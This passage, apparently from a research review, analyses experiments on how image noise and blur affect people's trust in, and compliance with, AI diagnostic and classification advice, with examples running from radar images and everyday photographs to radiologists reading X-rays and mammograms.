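Participants' scores show that they left useful advice unused. They started with 100 points and averaged 108.93 on poor images, or about 55% correct if the score was reset for each set of 96 images. A participant who ignored the images, answered "present" when the aid's confidence was 75% and "absent" when it was 25%, and guessed on the other trials would expect 124 points, or 62.5% correct. Even on the better images, participants averaged only 126.92 points. Despite the increase in compliance, their use of the aid on poor images therefore resembles the underuse that Bartlett and McCarley found with coloured dots.

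Spain also found that aided participants were no more sensitive than unaided ones, with a d-prime of 0.29 against 0.31, but this measure probably leaves out most of what the aid could contribute. At any one level of the aid's confidence, participants received the same message whether or not there was a target, so the message could not help them tell the two cases apart. It could help only if they reported more targets when the aid was more confident, and they did. The value of 0.29 is close to the average of the separate d-primes for each level, which suggests that Spain calculated sensitivity within levels and then averaged. For poor images, combining all the aided trials before calculating d-prime would give roughly 0.3 instead of about zero.

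### How participants read the aid's confidence

Participants trusted diagnoses most when the aid was 75% confident, with an average rating of 3.07. Trust averaged 2.57 at 50% confidence and 2.49 at 25%. Many said they relied on the aid only at 75% because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels.

That was a misunderstanding, because a rating of 25% was as informative as one of 75%. It meant that three pictures in four had no target. Participants seem to have taken low confidence as a sign of a poor system. Their answers were more sensible than their comments, though, because they reported fewer targets as the aid's confidence fell. Spain suggests that the message could instead have stated 75% confidence that no target was present. He adds that people also find negative statements hard to interpret, so the new wording would need testing. A doctor could similarly misread "possible pneumonia,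 25%" as a sign that the software was unreliable, when it means that pneumonia is unlikely.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret for the same reason. "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" could mean "Do you think there is a target?" or "Do you think the stated probability is right?" A participant who correctly thought a target was unlikely might give a low rating under the first reading and a high one under the second. Spain raises another possibility, that participants were rating the system's general ability rather than its diagnosis on that trial.

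### Changes over time

Spain expected people to become disillusioned with the expert aid faster than with the novice one. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) had found something like this in a simulated baggage-screening task. With an aid that was 70% reliable, people at first followed the supposed expert more often, but by the end they followed the supposed novice more. In Spain's experiment, the expert aid kept its advantage throughout. He suggests that people may forgive an aid more readily when it gives a degree of confidence rather than only marking a target as present or absent.

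Trust and compliance changed over time, mainly on the better images. Spain divided the trials into three successive periods. On better images with 75% confidence, participants reported a target on 74% of trials in the first period, 75% in the second and 63% in the third. Trust in those diagnoses fell from 3.23 in the second period to 3.02 in the third. He found no comparable pattern on poor images.

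He attributes the difference to the aid's errors being easier to notice on the better images. But participants were told after every trial whether their answer was right, so they could work out whether a target had been present even when they had seen almost nothing. If noticing errors were all that mattered, this feedback should have reduced the difference between poor and better images. People may instead judge an error more harshly when they could have avoided it themselves. Practice could also explain part of the decline in compliance. As participants learned to recognise friendly objects on the better images, they would have reported fewer targets without losing trust in the aid. However, practice would not explain why their trust ratings also fell.

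### From a radar image to a chest X-ray

The experiment compared very noisy images with almost unreadable ones. Even on Spain's better images, average d-prime was between 0.45 and 0.79, depending on the aid's confidence. An unbiased reader with a d-prime of 0.79 is right about 65% of the time when half of the images contain a target. In the earlier example, the emergency doctor was right on 90% of clear films and 70% of blurred ones. We can learn little from Spain's results about how she would respond to that change, because she can still read the blurred films, though with difficulty. The results apply more closely to a film on which she can make out almost nothing, but she could then repeat the X-ray, an option the students did not have.

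The students also had only their memory of the picture to check the advice against, and the message did not say where the target might be, so the advice could change what they reported but not what they saw. The doctor still has the film in front of her, and the software's box shows her where to look. If the blur is mild, she may find an abnormality there that she had missed, or recognise that movement caused the haze and reject the finding. If the blur is severe, she may look at the same haze again and see pneumonia because the box led her to expect it.

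## Experiments with unclear everyday images

Spain's aid only indicated that a target could be present, so his results cannot show whether noise made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Everyday photographs allow a more direct test, because people can easily tell whether a software label such as "teapot" is right when the picture is clear, but not when it is blurred.

Ingram and colleagues tested 74 people, most of them university students. Each participant saw 160 photographs of things such as animals, vehicles, food and household objects, labelled by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The labels were the classifier's real output, but the researchers chose the photographs so that half the labels were correct. They made half of the photographs unclear by cropping out part of the contents and then blurring what remained. That gave 40 photographs for each combination of clear or unclear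 picture and correct or incorrect label.

Participants first rated how familiar the picture's contents were. They then saw the label, rated its accuracy and their trust in the classifier, and either kept the label or typed their own. Anyone who thought the label was wrong but had no better one could write "No" or "Don't know".

| Photograph and label | Labels kept | Rated accuracy of label | Trust in classifier | Familiarity of contents |
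|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 86.9% | 92.2% | 72.1% | 92.9% |
| Clear, incorrect | 6.6% | 10.3% | 23.6% | 92.3% |
| Unclear, correct | 60.2% | 59.3% | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Unclear, incorrect | 31.3% | 34.5% | 36.1% | 29.9% |

The compliance difference (the share of correct labels participants kept minus the share of incorrect labels they kept) fell from 80 percentage points on clear photographs to 29 on unclear ones. Average compliance was 46.8% on clear photographs and 45.7% on unclear ones, and the researchers found no reliable overall effect of clarity on it. The labels participants kept were correct 93% of the time on clear photographs and 66% of the time on unclear ones.

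Under-reliance and over-reliance grew by similar amounts. Of the 40 correct labels in each set, participants rejected about 5 on clear photographs and 16 on unclear ones. Of the 40 incorrect labels, they kept about 3 on clear photographs and 13 on unclear ones. On difficult trials, participants were more likely to replace correct labels but not incorrect ones, although Ingram and colleagues suggest that they were more likely to replace labels in general.

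The two changes cancelled out because the classifier was right exactly half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and participants had kept correct and incorrect labels at the same rates as in the experiment, average compliance would have fallen from 79% to 57%. People would probably treat a more accurate classifier differently, so this is not a prediction for clinics. But the same change in behaviour can shift average compliance a lot or not at all, depending on how often the AI is right.

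### Limits of the comparison

The photographs with incorrect labels were harder to recognise even before participants saw the labels. Among the unclear photographs, participants gave these an average familiarity rating of 30%, compared with 41% for those with correct labels. The researchers added the blur only for display, but they seem to have cropped the photographs before classification, and some crops may have left too little of the object for either the classifier or a person to recognise. The difference in familiarity probably exaggerates the fall in the compliance difference, because participants were less able to check the incorrect labels.

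The experiment also had no trials without labels, so it did not directly measure how much the classifier influenced people. But participants could type anything, and someone who ignored the classifier would rarely have made its exact mistakes. The classifier was therefore probably responsible for most of the incorrect labels they kept on unclear photographs. Some participants may have kept a label only because they had no better idea. If that had been common, they would have kept labels much more often than they believed them, but on unclear photographs the two rates were close.

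None of the participants was reading images as a clinician, and mistakes had no consequences. The software was also wrong half the time, and a hospital would not use software that unreliable. Participants could see its errors on the clear photographs, which may have made them less willing to rely on it for the unclear ones.

### Trust moved towards the middle

On unclear photographs, trust fell from 72% to 51% when the label was correct and rose from 24% to 36% when it was incorrect. The gap shrank from 48 points to 15, as the researchers had predicted. Overall, trust fell by about 4 points, while average compliance stayed almost the same. Spain's experiment also found slightly lower trust without a matching fall in compliance.

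The ratings are hard to interpret. The instructions asked participants to rate the classifier over the whole experiment, so ratings should have changed slowly. Yet on clear photographs, they differed by 48 points between correct and incorrect labels. Participants seem to have been rating the latest label, at least in part. The slider also returned to 50% before each trial, so unsure participants may have moved it only a little, which would have pulled their ratings towards the middle.

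Trust and compliance could still differ on a single photograph. When the classifier called a rowboat a speedboat, most participants replaced the label, but their trust stayed fairly high. A doctor might likewise reject the software's diagnosis of pneumonia but give it credit for marking a real abnormality.

Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, had found the same pattern with cluttered baggage scans. According to Ingram and colleagues, people with a stronger general tendency to trust machines also trusted the scanner more when the luggage was cluttered. When they could not judge the scanner's performance, they may have relied on their attitude to machines in general.

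The photograph experiment gives this idea weak support. People who were more inclined to trust machines tended to report slightly more trust in the classifier on unclear photographs, with correlations of 0.14 for correct labels and 0.12 for incorrect ones. But they did not tend to keep more of its incorrect labels on those photographs (a correlation of 0.01).

### Photographs with graded noise

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Irvine, asked people recruited online to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and bicycle. They used eight levels of phase noise and recorded how well people did without advice. Phase noise treats a picture as a sum of overlapping wave patterns and shifts each pattern by a random amount, which breaks up the outlines of objects. People were almost always right at the lowest level,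 which had no noise, but did little better than guessing (6%) at the highest.

The AI classified the same noisy photographs. The researchers trained three versions: one less accurate than the average person on these photographs, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with only one version. The AI displayed the 16 categories in a grid and shaded the likely ones green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

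In one experiment, 60 people saw the AI's advice beside the photograph in blocks of 48 trials, each followed by 16 trials without advice. In the other, 75 people first gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Participants in both experiments rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and learned the correct answer after every trial. People who saw the advice with the photograph were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time with the least, middle and most accurate versions of the AI. People who answered first were right 56%, 61% and 65% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that answering first affected accuracy.

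### How the model infers reliance

Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate how often people follow the AI when the advice is already on the screen. It first uses the trials without advice to estimate θ, the probability that a particular person would classify a particular photograph correctly on her own:

log[θ / (1 − θ)] = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the photograph's difficulty, and s is how sharply the photograph separates more able people from less able ones. Under the model's assumption, a person who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the other 15 categories, so the chance of making the AI's particular mistake unaided is ε = (1 − θ)/15.

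The model then assumes that she keeps her answer if the AI agrees with it, and switches to the AI's answer with probability α if it does not. This gives the probability that her final answer matches the AI's:

- When the AI is right: θ + (1 − θ)α
- When the AI is wrong: ε + (1 − ε)α

Suppose a participant would be right on 60% of noisy photographs unaided, and she gives the AI's answer on 80% of those where the AI is right. She would have agreed with the AI on 60% of these anyway, so she switched to its answer on half of the remaining 40%, which makes α 50%. The 80% agreement rate therefore greatly overstates her willingness to change her mind.

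If α is the same for right and wrong advice, subtracting the second formula from the first gives the compliance difference:

(θ − ε)(1 − α)

The difference can therefore shrink because she recognises fewer objects or because she defers more often. With α held at 50%, so that her willingness to defer does not change, the difference falls from 47 points when her unaided accuracy is 95% to 29 points when it is 60%. If noise also raised α to 70%, the difference would fall to 17 points.

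A rough version of this calculation suggests that average compliance stayed level in the experiment with blurred photographs because people deferred more often on unclear images but recognised fewer of the correctly labelled objects themselves. If people almost never made the classifier's mistakes on their own, the share of incorrect labels they kept estimates α. This share rose from about 7% on clear photographs to 31% on unclear ones. The shares of correct labels kept then imply that unaided recognition fell from about 86% to 42%. The estimate of 31% is probably too high, because the incorrectly labelled photographs were less familiar.

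The full model lets α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the version of the AI. When the advice comes first, the model must also estimate how confident the person would have been without it. Image noise can affect α only through these factors, so the model cannot show whether people distrust advice about a noisy image because they expect the noise to make the AI less accurate too.

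### When people followed the AI

When people answered before seeing the AI's advice, Tejeda and colleagues could observe α directly as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer. People switched more often when their own confidence was low, when the AI's was high, and when they had a more accurate version of the AI. The model's estimates for people who saw the advice with the photograph followed the same broad pattern. This supports the model, though the two groups were different people and the estimates did not exactly match the observed values.

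The least accurate version still improved people's performance, although it was less accurate than they were on average. They could gain from it by using its answer when they were unsure and its confidence was high. The emergency doctor would need to weigh the evidence in this way for each film to do better than both her own reading and the software.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Participants were more likely to change their answers when the photographs were noisier. But the paper does not state that this result covers only cases where the participant's first answer disagreed with the AI's. People make more mistakes on noisier photographs, so they probably disagree with the AI more often and have more chances to switch. The increase may therefore partly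 reflect more disagreement rather than a greater willingness to defer.

The letter-detection experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010) suggests the same conclusion, since people were more likely to accept the aid's advice on harder trials. If the aid was usually right, people who ignored it would have agreed with it less on those trials because they would have made more mistakes. A rise in agreement would then mean that the aid influenced them more. However, Ingram and colleagues, who describe the experiment, do not say how accurate the aid was.

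In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers reported no automation bias among 132 people who did a similar task with the AI's advice shown beside the photograph. They compared people's accuracy with what it would have been if they had always chosen the AI's answer. People did better than this with the least accurate of the three AI versions and came close to it with the other two. This rules out the possibility that people always followed the AI, but they could still have followed it too often.

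The paper also describes people's use of the advice as nearly optimal. On average, people came close to its upper limit, which is the accuracy of someone who is right whenever either they or the AI is right. Tejeda and colleagues used an easier standard, comparing people's switching with randomly generated strategies. People scored in or near the top 10%, but random strategies include foolish ones, such as deferring to the AI most when the person is certain and the AI is not.

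These results are much better than those of Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who gained only about a third of the possible benefit when judging coloured dots. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure; having to state their confidence may have made participants think harder; and the feedback taught them how good the AI was. But feedback and confidence ratings cannot be enough, because Spain's students had both and still made poor use of their aid. Familiarity with the objects may matter more. Radiologists have some familiarity with chest films, but they rarely learn within seconds whether they were right.

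### Showing the AI's confidence

When people cannot judge the AI's advice from the image, showing them its confidence might help. Ingram and colleagues compared three ways of displaying confidence with a version that showed none. One coloured the label red, yellow or green, another gave a percentage, and the third was a bar graph of the five most likely labels. Average trust was 44.7% without confidence information and between 45.3% and 47.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of the displays did not depend on whether the photograph was clear or whether the label was correct.

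Because half the labels were wrong, a useful display would have raised trust in the correct labels and lowered it in the incorrect ones, rather than raising average trust. None of the displays did this reliably. The paper does not report how much more confident the classifier was when it was right, so participants may have ignored helpful information or had none to use. Half the participants still preferred the bar graph, and only 7% preferred to have no confidence information. They took about three seconds longer per photograph with the bar graph than without it.

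In the experiment with 135 people, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed some participants the shaded grid and others only the AI's most likely answer. The effect of showing the AI's confidence depended on how accurate the AI was. The figures below are all changes in odds, adjusted for noise level.

| Accuracy of the AI | Odds of changing one's answer | Odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
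| Below the average person's | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| About the same | 41% higher | No reliable change |
| Above the average person's | 30% lower | 14% higher |

The confidence of the least accurate AI version was also the least reliable guide to whether its answers were right, which may be why showing that confidence did harm. The experiment cannot separate the effects of low accuracy and misleading confidence, because the same version had both. The grid also showed the AI's second and third choices, so people may have been responding to those as well as to the confidence. The paper mentions no adjustment for each person having given 192 answers. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, the differences are less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

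This matters because poor images can make diagnostic software less accurate. If the software still shows high confidence on a blurred image, a doctor who sees "78%" may change a correct reading to a wrong one.

### What the photographs add to the radar experiments

When the photographs were blurred, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes and rejected more of its correct answers. Spain's design could not measure this effect.

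The graded noise levels also include images that are much easier to read than Spain's. Tejeda and colleagues found that advice improved accuracy most at intermediate levels of noise. People hardly needed help with clear photographs, and the AI probably couldn't identify the object in the noisiest ones either. The emergency doctor's film is in the middle range, where she can still make out most of the lung and the software may help, unless the blur has made the software much less accurate too.

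## Studies of clinicians reading medical images with AI advice

Clinicians know X-rays far better than the students in Spain's study knew radar pictures, and they are responsible for the patients. Direct evidence about how they treat AI advice on poor images comes mainly from one small study by Rainey and colleagues, and image quality was not its main subject. Three experienced radiographers piloted the study materials and complained that many of the X-rays were of low diagnostic quality. The researchers then added a question asking participants to rate the images in each examination from 0 (undiagnostic) to 5 (excellent).

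Twelve reporting radiographers, three from each country of the UK, read X-rays of the upper limb, from the fingers to the shoulder. Each person read 18 of the 30 examinations, which gave 216 sets of answers. They recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's heatmap and verdict. They then rated their trust in the AI and said whether they agreed with it and whether it would have changed their mind.

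The researchers compared these answers using Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the answer with the higher quality rating in a pair, for example, also has the higher trust rating. Tau runs from −1 to 1. Positive values in the table mean the two measures tended to rise together, and zero means no tendency either way. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.219 would mean the two ratings pointed the same way in 61% of pairs.

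| Answers compared | Kendall's tau | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality and trust | 0.219 | Yes |
| Image quality and agreement with the AI's verdict | 0.238 | Yes |
| Image quality and willingness to change one's mind | −0.086 | No |
| Trust and agreement with the AI's verdict | 0.309 | Yes |
| Trust and willingness to change one's mind | 0.007 | No |

Radiographers trusted the AI more and agreed with it more on images they rated as better. Their willingness to change their minds had no detectable link to image quality or trust.

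The AI's diagnosis differed from the radiographers' majority diagnosis on four of the 30 examinations. In three, the AI reported an abnormality that most radiographers did not see, and in the other it missed one that most of them did. The average quality ratings of these four were 2.0, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0, all below the overall mean of 3.1. If half of the examinations were below the mean, four chosen at random would all be below it about 5% of the time. This suggests that the AI and the radiographers may have been more likely to disagree on poorer images, but one of the four was barely below average.

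### Other explanations for the link with trust

Rainey and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI less when they cannot clearly see the area it highlights. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary image quality, so the examinations with low quality ratings may have differed in other ways. For example, a subtle fracture could make an image seem poor and also make the AI's advice harder to believe.

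Another difficulty is that, according to the paper's methods, participants rated image quality last, after they had seen the AI's verdict and rated their trust. A radiographer who could not find the abnormality reported by the AI might have blamed the image and rated it lower, so a low rating could be a result of disagreeing with the AI rather than a cause. *The impact of forms of AI feedback and image quality* (Rainey, McConnell and colleagues, 2024), a conference version about the same 12 people, refers to "initial image quality", but the full paper clearly places the question at the end.

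Agreement probably explains part of the link between image quality and trust, because people tend to trust an AI that agrees with them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading and only 3% when it conflicted with their first impression. If poor images cause more disagreements, trust will fall on those images even if clinicians don't consider image quality. A rough calculation that holds agreement constant reduces the tau between quality and trust in the radiographer study from 0.22 to about 0.16.

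The statistical tests also treated the 216 sets of answers as independent, although they came from 12 people and 30 examinations. Someone who rates generously will tend to give high scores for both image quality and trust, which creates a correlation between them even if quality has no effect on trust. A few examinations can also have a large influence. All seven radiographers who read one examination disagreed with the AI, as did six of the seven who read another, and these two examinations account for 13 of the 23 outright disagreements. If the 216 sets of answers carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, a tau of 0.219 would not be statistically significant.

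The study may also have missed a stronger effect, because it compared good images only with mediocre ones. The researchers excluded X-rays with surgical metal or artefacts that hid much of the anatomy, rejected others for poor quality, and adjusted the light, clarity and colour of those they kept.

Even if poor image quality did lower the radiographers' trust in the AI, they may have been right to trust it less. The researchers could not check whether the AI was less accurate on the poorer images, because they had no independent diagnoses and used the participants' majority view as the truth. The participants often disagreed on the six examinations that everyone read, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When the AI and the majority differed on a poor image, either could have been wrong.

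The study's weakest result is on whether radiographers would change their minds. Of the 216 answers, only two were a definite yes, 35 were "maybe", and 179 were no. With so few changes, the study could not have detected a modest effect of image quality. The radiographers also had little reason to change their minds, since they fully or partly agreed with the AI in 193 cases. And the question asked what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would write in a real report.

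### No experiment found that varied image quality

A better test would show clinicians the same medical images at different levels of quality, with both correct and incorrect AI advice. A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no such experiment. It did not include separate searches for ultrasound, retinal photographs, skin photographs, endoscopy or pathology, so a relevant study may exist in one of those fields.

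Researchers have concentrated on factors other than image quality. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, identifies four commonly studied ones: clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, the AI's explanations, and whether its advice was correct. Only five of the reviewed studies measured performance, attitudes and decisions together, so studies that found no benefit from AI often could not show why.

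Trust research relies heavily on self-reports. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 used self-reports. Such studies could easily miss an effect of image quality on behaviour, since Spain found that trust and compliance could change differently, as did Ingram and colleagues.

Some related experiments vary the quality of the AI's advice rather than the quality of the image. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the "degradation" condition makes the advice worse. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists classified photographs of skin lesions while the researchers varied whether the advice was correct. Similar experiments in radiology show how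 often clinicians accept wrong advice when nobody has deliberately made the images worse.

### Wrong advice on ordinary images

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

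Radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. Their accuracy did not detectably depend on where they thought the advice came from. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still misled them. A radiologist's stated opinion of an AI is therefore a poor guide to how she will use its advice, whatever the image quality.

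The researchers also classed participants as "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. This applied to 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other doctors were right every time. Each person saw only two cases with wrong advice, so these figures are weak evidence that some doctors are consistently gullible and others consistently critical.

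The percentages imply that radiologists were wrong on about half of those cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about 25% would be wrong on both and 25% right on both, which is close to the actual results. The other doctors were wrong on about 62% of the cases, so the same calculation predicts that 39% would be wrong on both and 14% right on both. The results are therefore weak evidence that susceptibility is a stable personal trait. A hospital could not use a test this short to decide which of its doctors need protection from wrong advice on poor images.

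Because every X-ray came with advice, the experiment also cannot show how much of the gap came from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming. But the researchers randomised which X-rays had wrong advice for each participant, so the gap did not arise simply because those X-rays were harder.

A later experiment with 220 US physicians had a similar design, again with eight chest X-rays and two pieces of wrong advice. Participants looked at each X-ray first, then saw advice from a simulated AI and chose whether to accept, modify or reject it. Along with the advice, some participants saw a box around the important area of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

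| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example of the disease | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was correct. The researchers interpret this as relying on the advice without checking it. But a box could also make checking faster, at least when the physician can see what is inside it.

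The researchers randomly assigned the AI's displayed confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%, so it did not indicate whether the advice was correct. It had no detectable effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their final diagnosis. When the advice was correct, radiologists benefited from boxes only if the displayed confidence was below 80%, and the other physicians only if it was 80% or higher. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of displayed confidence from that of box precision.

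### What expertise protects against

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast findings and deciding what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience.

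| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category, and so agreed with the AI, about 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they chose an incorrect category about 80% of the time. If all those errors matched the AI's suggestion, they followed wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones, a compliance difference of approximately zero. For the very experienced radiologists, the difference would be at least 28 percentage points. The true differences could be larger because some errors may not have matched the AI's suggestion.

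*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, another mammography study, supports the idea that radiologists were copying the AI's errors. They were correct 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and incorrect 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Their errors also tended to be in the same direction as the AI's and of similar size on the BI-RADS scale. Difficult images alone can't easily explain this similarity, because a reader who wasn't influenced by the AI would have no particular reason to be wrong in the same way.

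In that study, however, radiologists' error rates did not differ significantly by experience. The advantage in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is based on only five very experienced people. Both experiments measured whether readers chose the right category, but a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

Expertise can affect both the number and the kind of errors an AI causes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared brain scan readings with and without AI. With AI, inexperienced readers' sensitivity, the share of aneurysms they detected, rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although this fall was not statistically significant. More experienced readers already detected at least 94% of aneurysms without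 AI, so it could add little. Across all readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%.

Experts often have little to gain from AI advice on ordinary images. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that correct advice with an explanation helped doctors who were not radiologists. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases, which left less room for improvement. An expert who rarely needs help with a clear chest X-ray might benefit from AI advice on a blurred one, if the software could still analyze it.

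Poor images could reduce the protection that expertise gives against wrong AI advice. A radiologist may catch an AI's mistake by seeing that a supposed nodule is the end of a rib, for example, but blur may hide the detail she needs. She may still do better than a junior doctor because she recognises the blur and knows which diagnoses she cannot check because of it. The gap between experts and novices could therefore grow or shrink on poor images, and the experiments on images of ordinary quality do not show which is more likely.

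### When the AI makes its own mistakes

In many of these experiments, researchers chose which advice would be wrong. Real software is more likely to fail on some images than others, and clinicians may find the same images difficult. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI advice. Comparing only their assisted readings would have attributed errors to the AI that they would have made without it.

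In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with software that had performed well in the laboratory but did poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. The software was right on 12 of 21 examinations. Since 12 of the 21 showed no abnormality, software that always answered "no pathology" would have been right just as often.

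| Stage | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI feedback | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After the heatmap | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| After the AI's verdict and confidence | 62.6% | 57.5% |

Participants' final answers were about 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was correct. This gap understates the effect of the advice, because participants started out more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong. Between their initial and final answers, accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by 5 when it was wrong, a difference of 18 points.

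Even these changes are uncertain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their early answers for each image separately but their final answer for the whole examination, which had two or more images. A fracture may be visible from the side but not from the front, so someone who correctly saw nothing on the front view could have been counted as wrong at first and right at the end without any influence from the AI.

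When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 10 points among students and 4 among qualified radiographers. The qualified group was more accurate throughout, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Students said the AI had changed their minds in 33% of responses after the verdict, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. Both groups trusted the AI less by the end, with average ratings falling by 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 5. This fall was partly justified, because the software could display high confidence when it was wrong, including 99.3% in one examination where it missed an abnormality.

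This software had a problem with images that may have looked ordinary to the radiographers. The experiment is therefore more like a hospital using an unfamiliar X-ray detector than a patient moving during the exposure. It shows that readers can lose trust in an AI and still follow some of its mistakes.

Because of pandemic restrictions, participants in the same experiment used their own devices. Of the 94 participants, 40 read the X-rays on a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation. The researchers think this may explain the low overall accuracy, but they report no comparison between devices. Such a comparison would have been only a rough guide, since people who chose phones may have differed from the others in experience or care. Assigning devices at random would have tested the effect of poor viewing conditions while keeping the AI advice the same for everyone.

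### Rejecting correct advice

Experiments that include a lot of wrong advice draw attention to over-reliance, but under-reliance did more harm in the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

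Participants who rejected correct advice tended to be very uncertain, and rejecting it harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

The link with uncertainty seems to conflict with Lee and Moray and with Tejeda and colleagues, who found that people who doubted themselves relied more on automation. But the uncertainty could result from disagreement with the AI. A radiologist who sees no bleeding and learns that the AI detected some may keep her answer but become less sure of it.

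*Calibrating Reliance* reports that under-reliance was more common and did more harm than over-reliance. More than 300 medical professionals took part in simulations that included knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy of the gut. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and their reliance on it was appropriate less than half of the time.

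These studies may disagree with the earlier ones partly because they differ in whether people gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI advice. People who have already written down a diagnosis may defend it, whereas people who see the advice alongside the image may look for signs that the advice is right. Rainey and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis first, and their radiographers almost never said they would change it. Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that answering first affected accuracy, but their participants named objects in photographs and had no professional judgement to defend.

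Reliance on AI advice also depends on who receives it. In the dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, misleading advice reduced performance from 0.510 to 0.439, a fall of 7 percentage points. Non-experts who judged art with misleading advice lost 17 points. The dermatology participants were better than the non-experts at keeping a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, but they were also less likely to replace a wrong answer when the AI was right. Caution that protects clinicians from wrong advice can therefore also keep them from benefiting from good advice. The two tasks were different, so expertise may not fully explain the gap between the groups.

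Whether under-reliance or over-reliance does more harm also depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. For example, suppose that the emergency doctor, whose figures are invented, switches to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree, whether the AI is right or wrong.

| Per 1,000 films | Correct AI answers she rejects | Wrong AI answers she adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Blur affects only her copy | 128 | 53 |
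| Blur affects her and the AI | 98 | 123 |

The clinician behaves the same way in both rows. Under-reliance does more harm when the AI can still read the blurred film well, and over-reliance does more when blur has made the AI less accurate than she is. The finding that under-reliance is worse on ordinary head scans may therefore not hold for poor ones. A campaign to make clinicians trust the AI more could help in the first case and do harm in the second.

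### Difficult images and poor images

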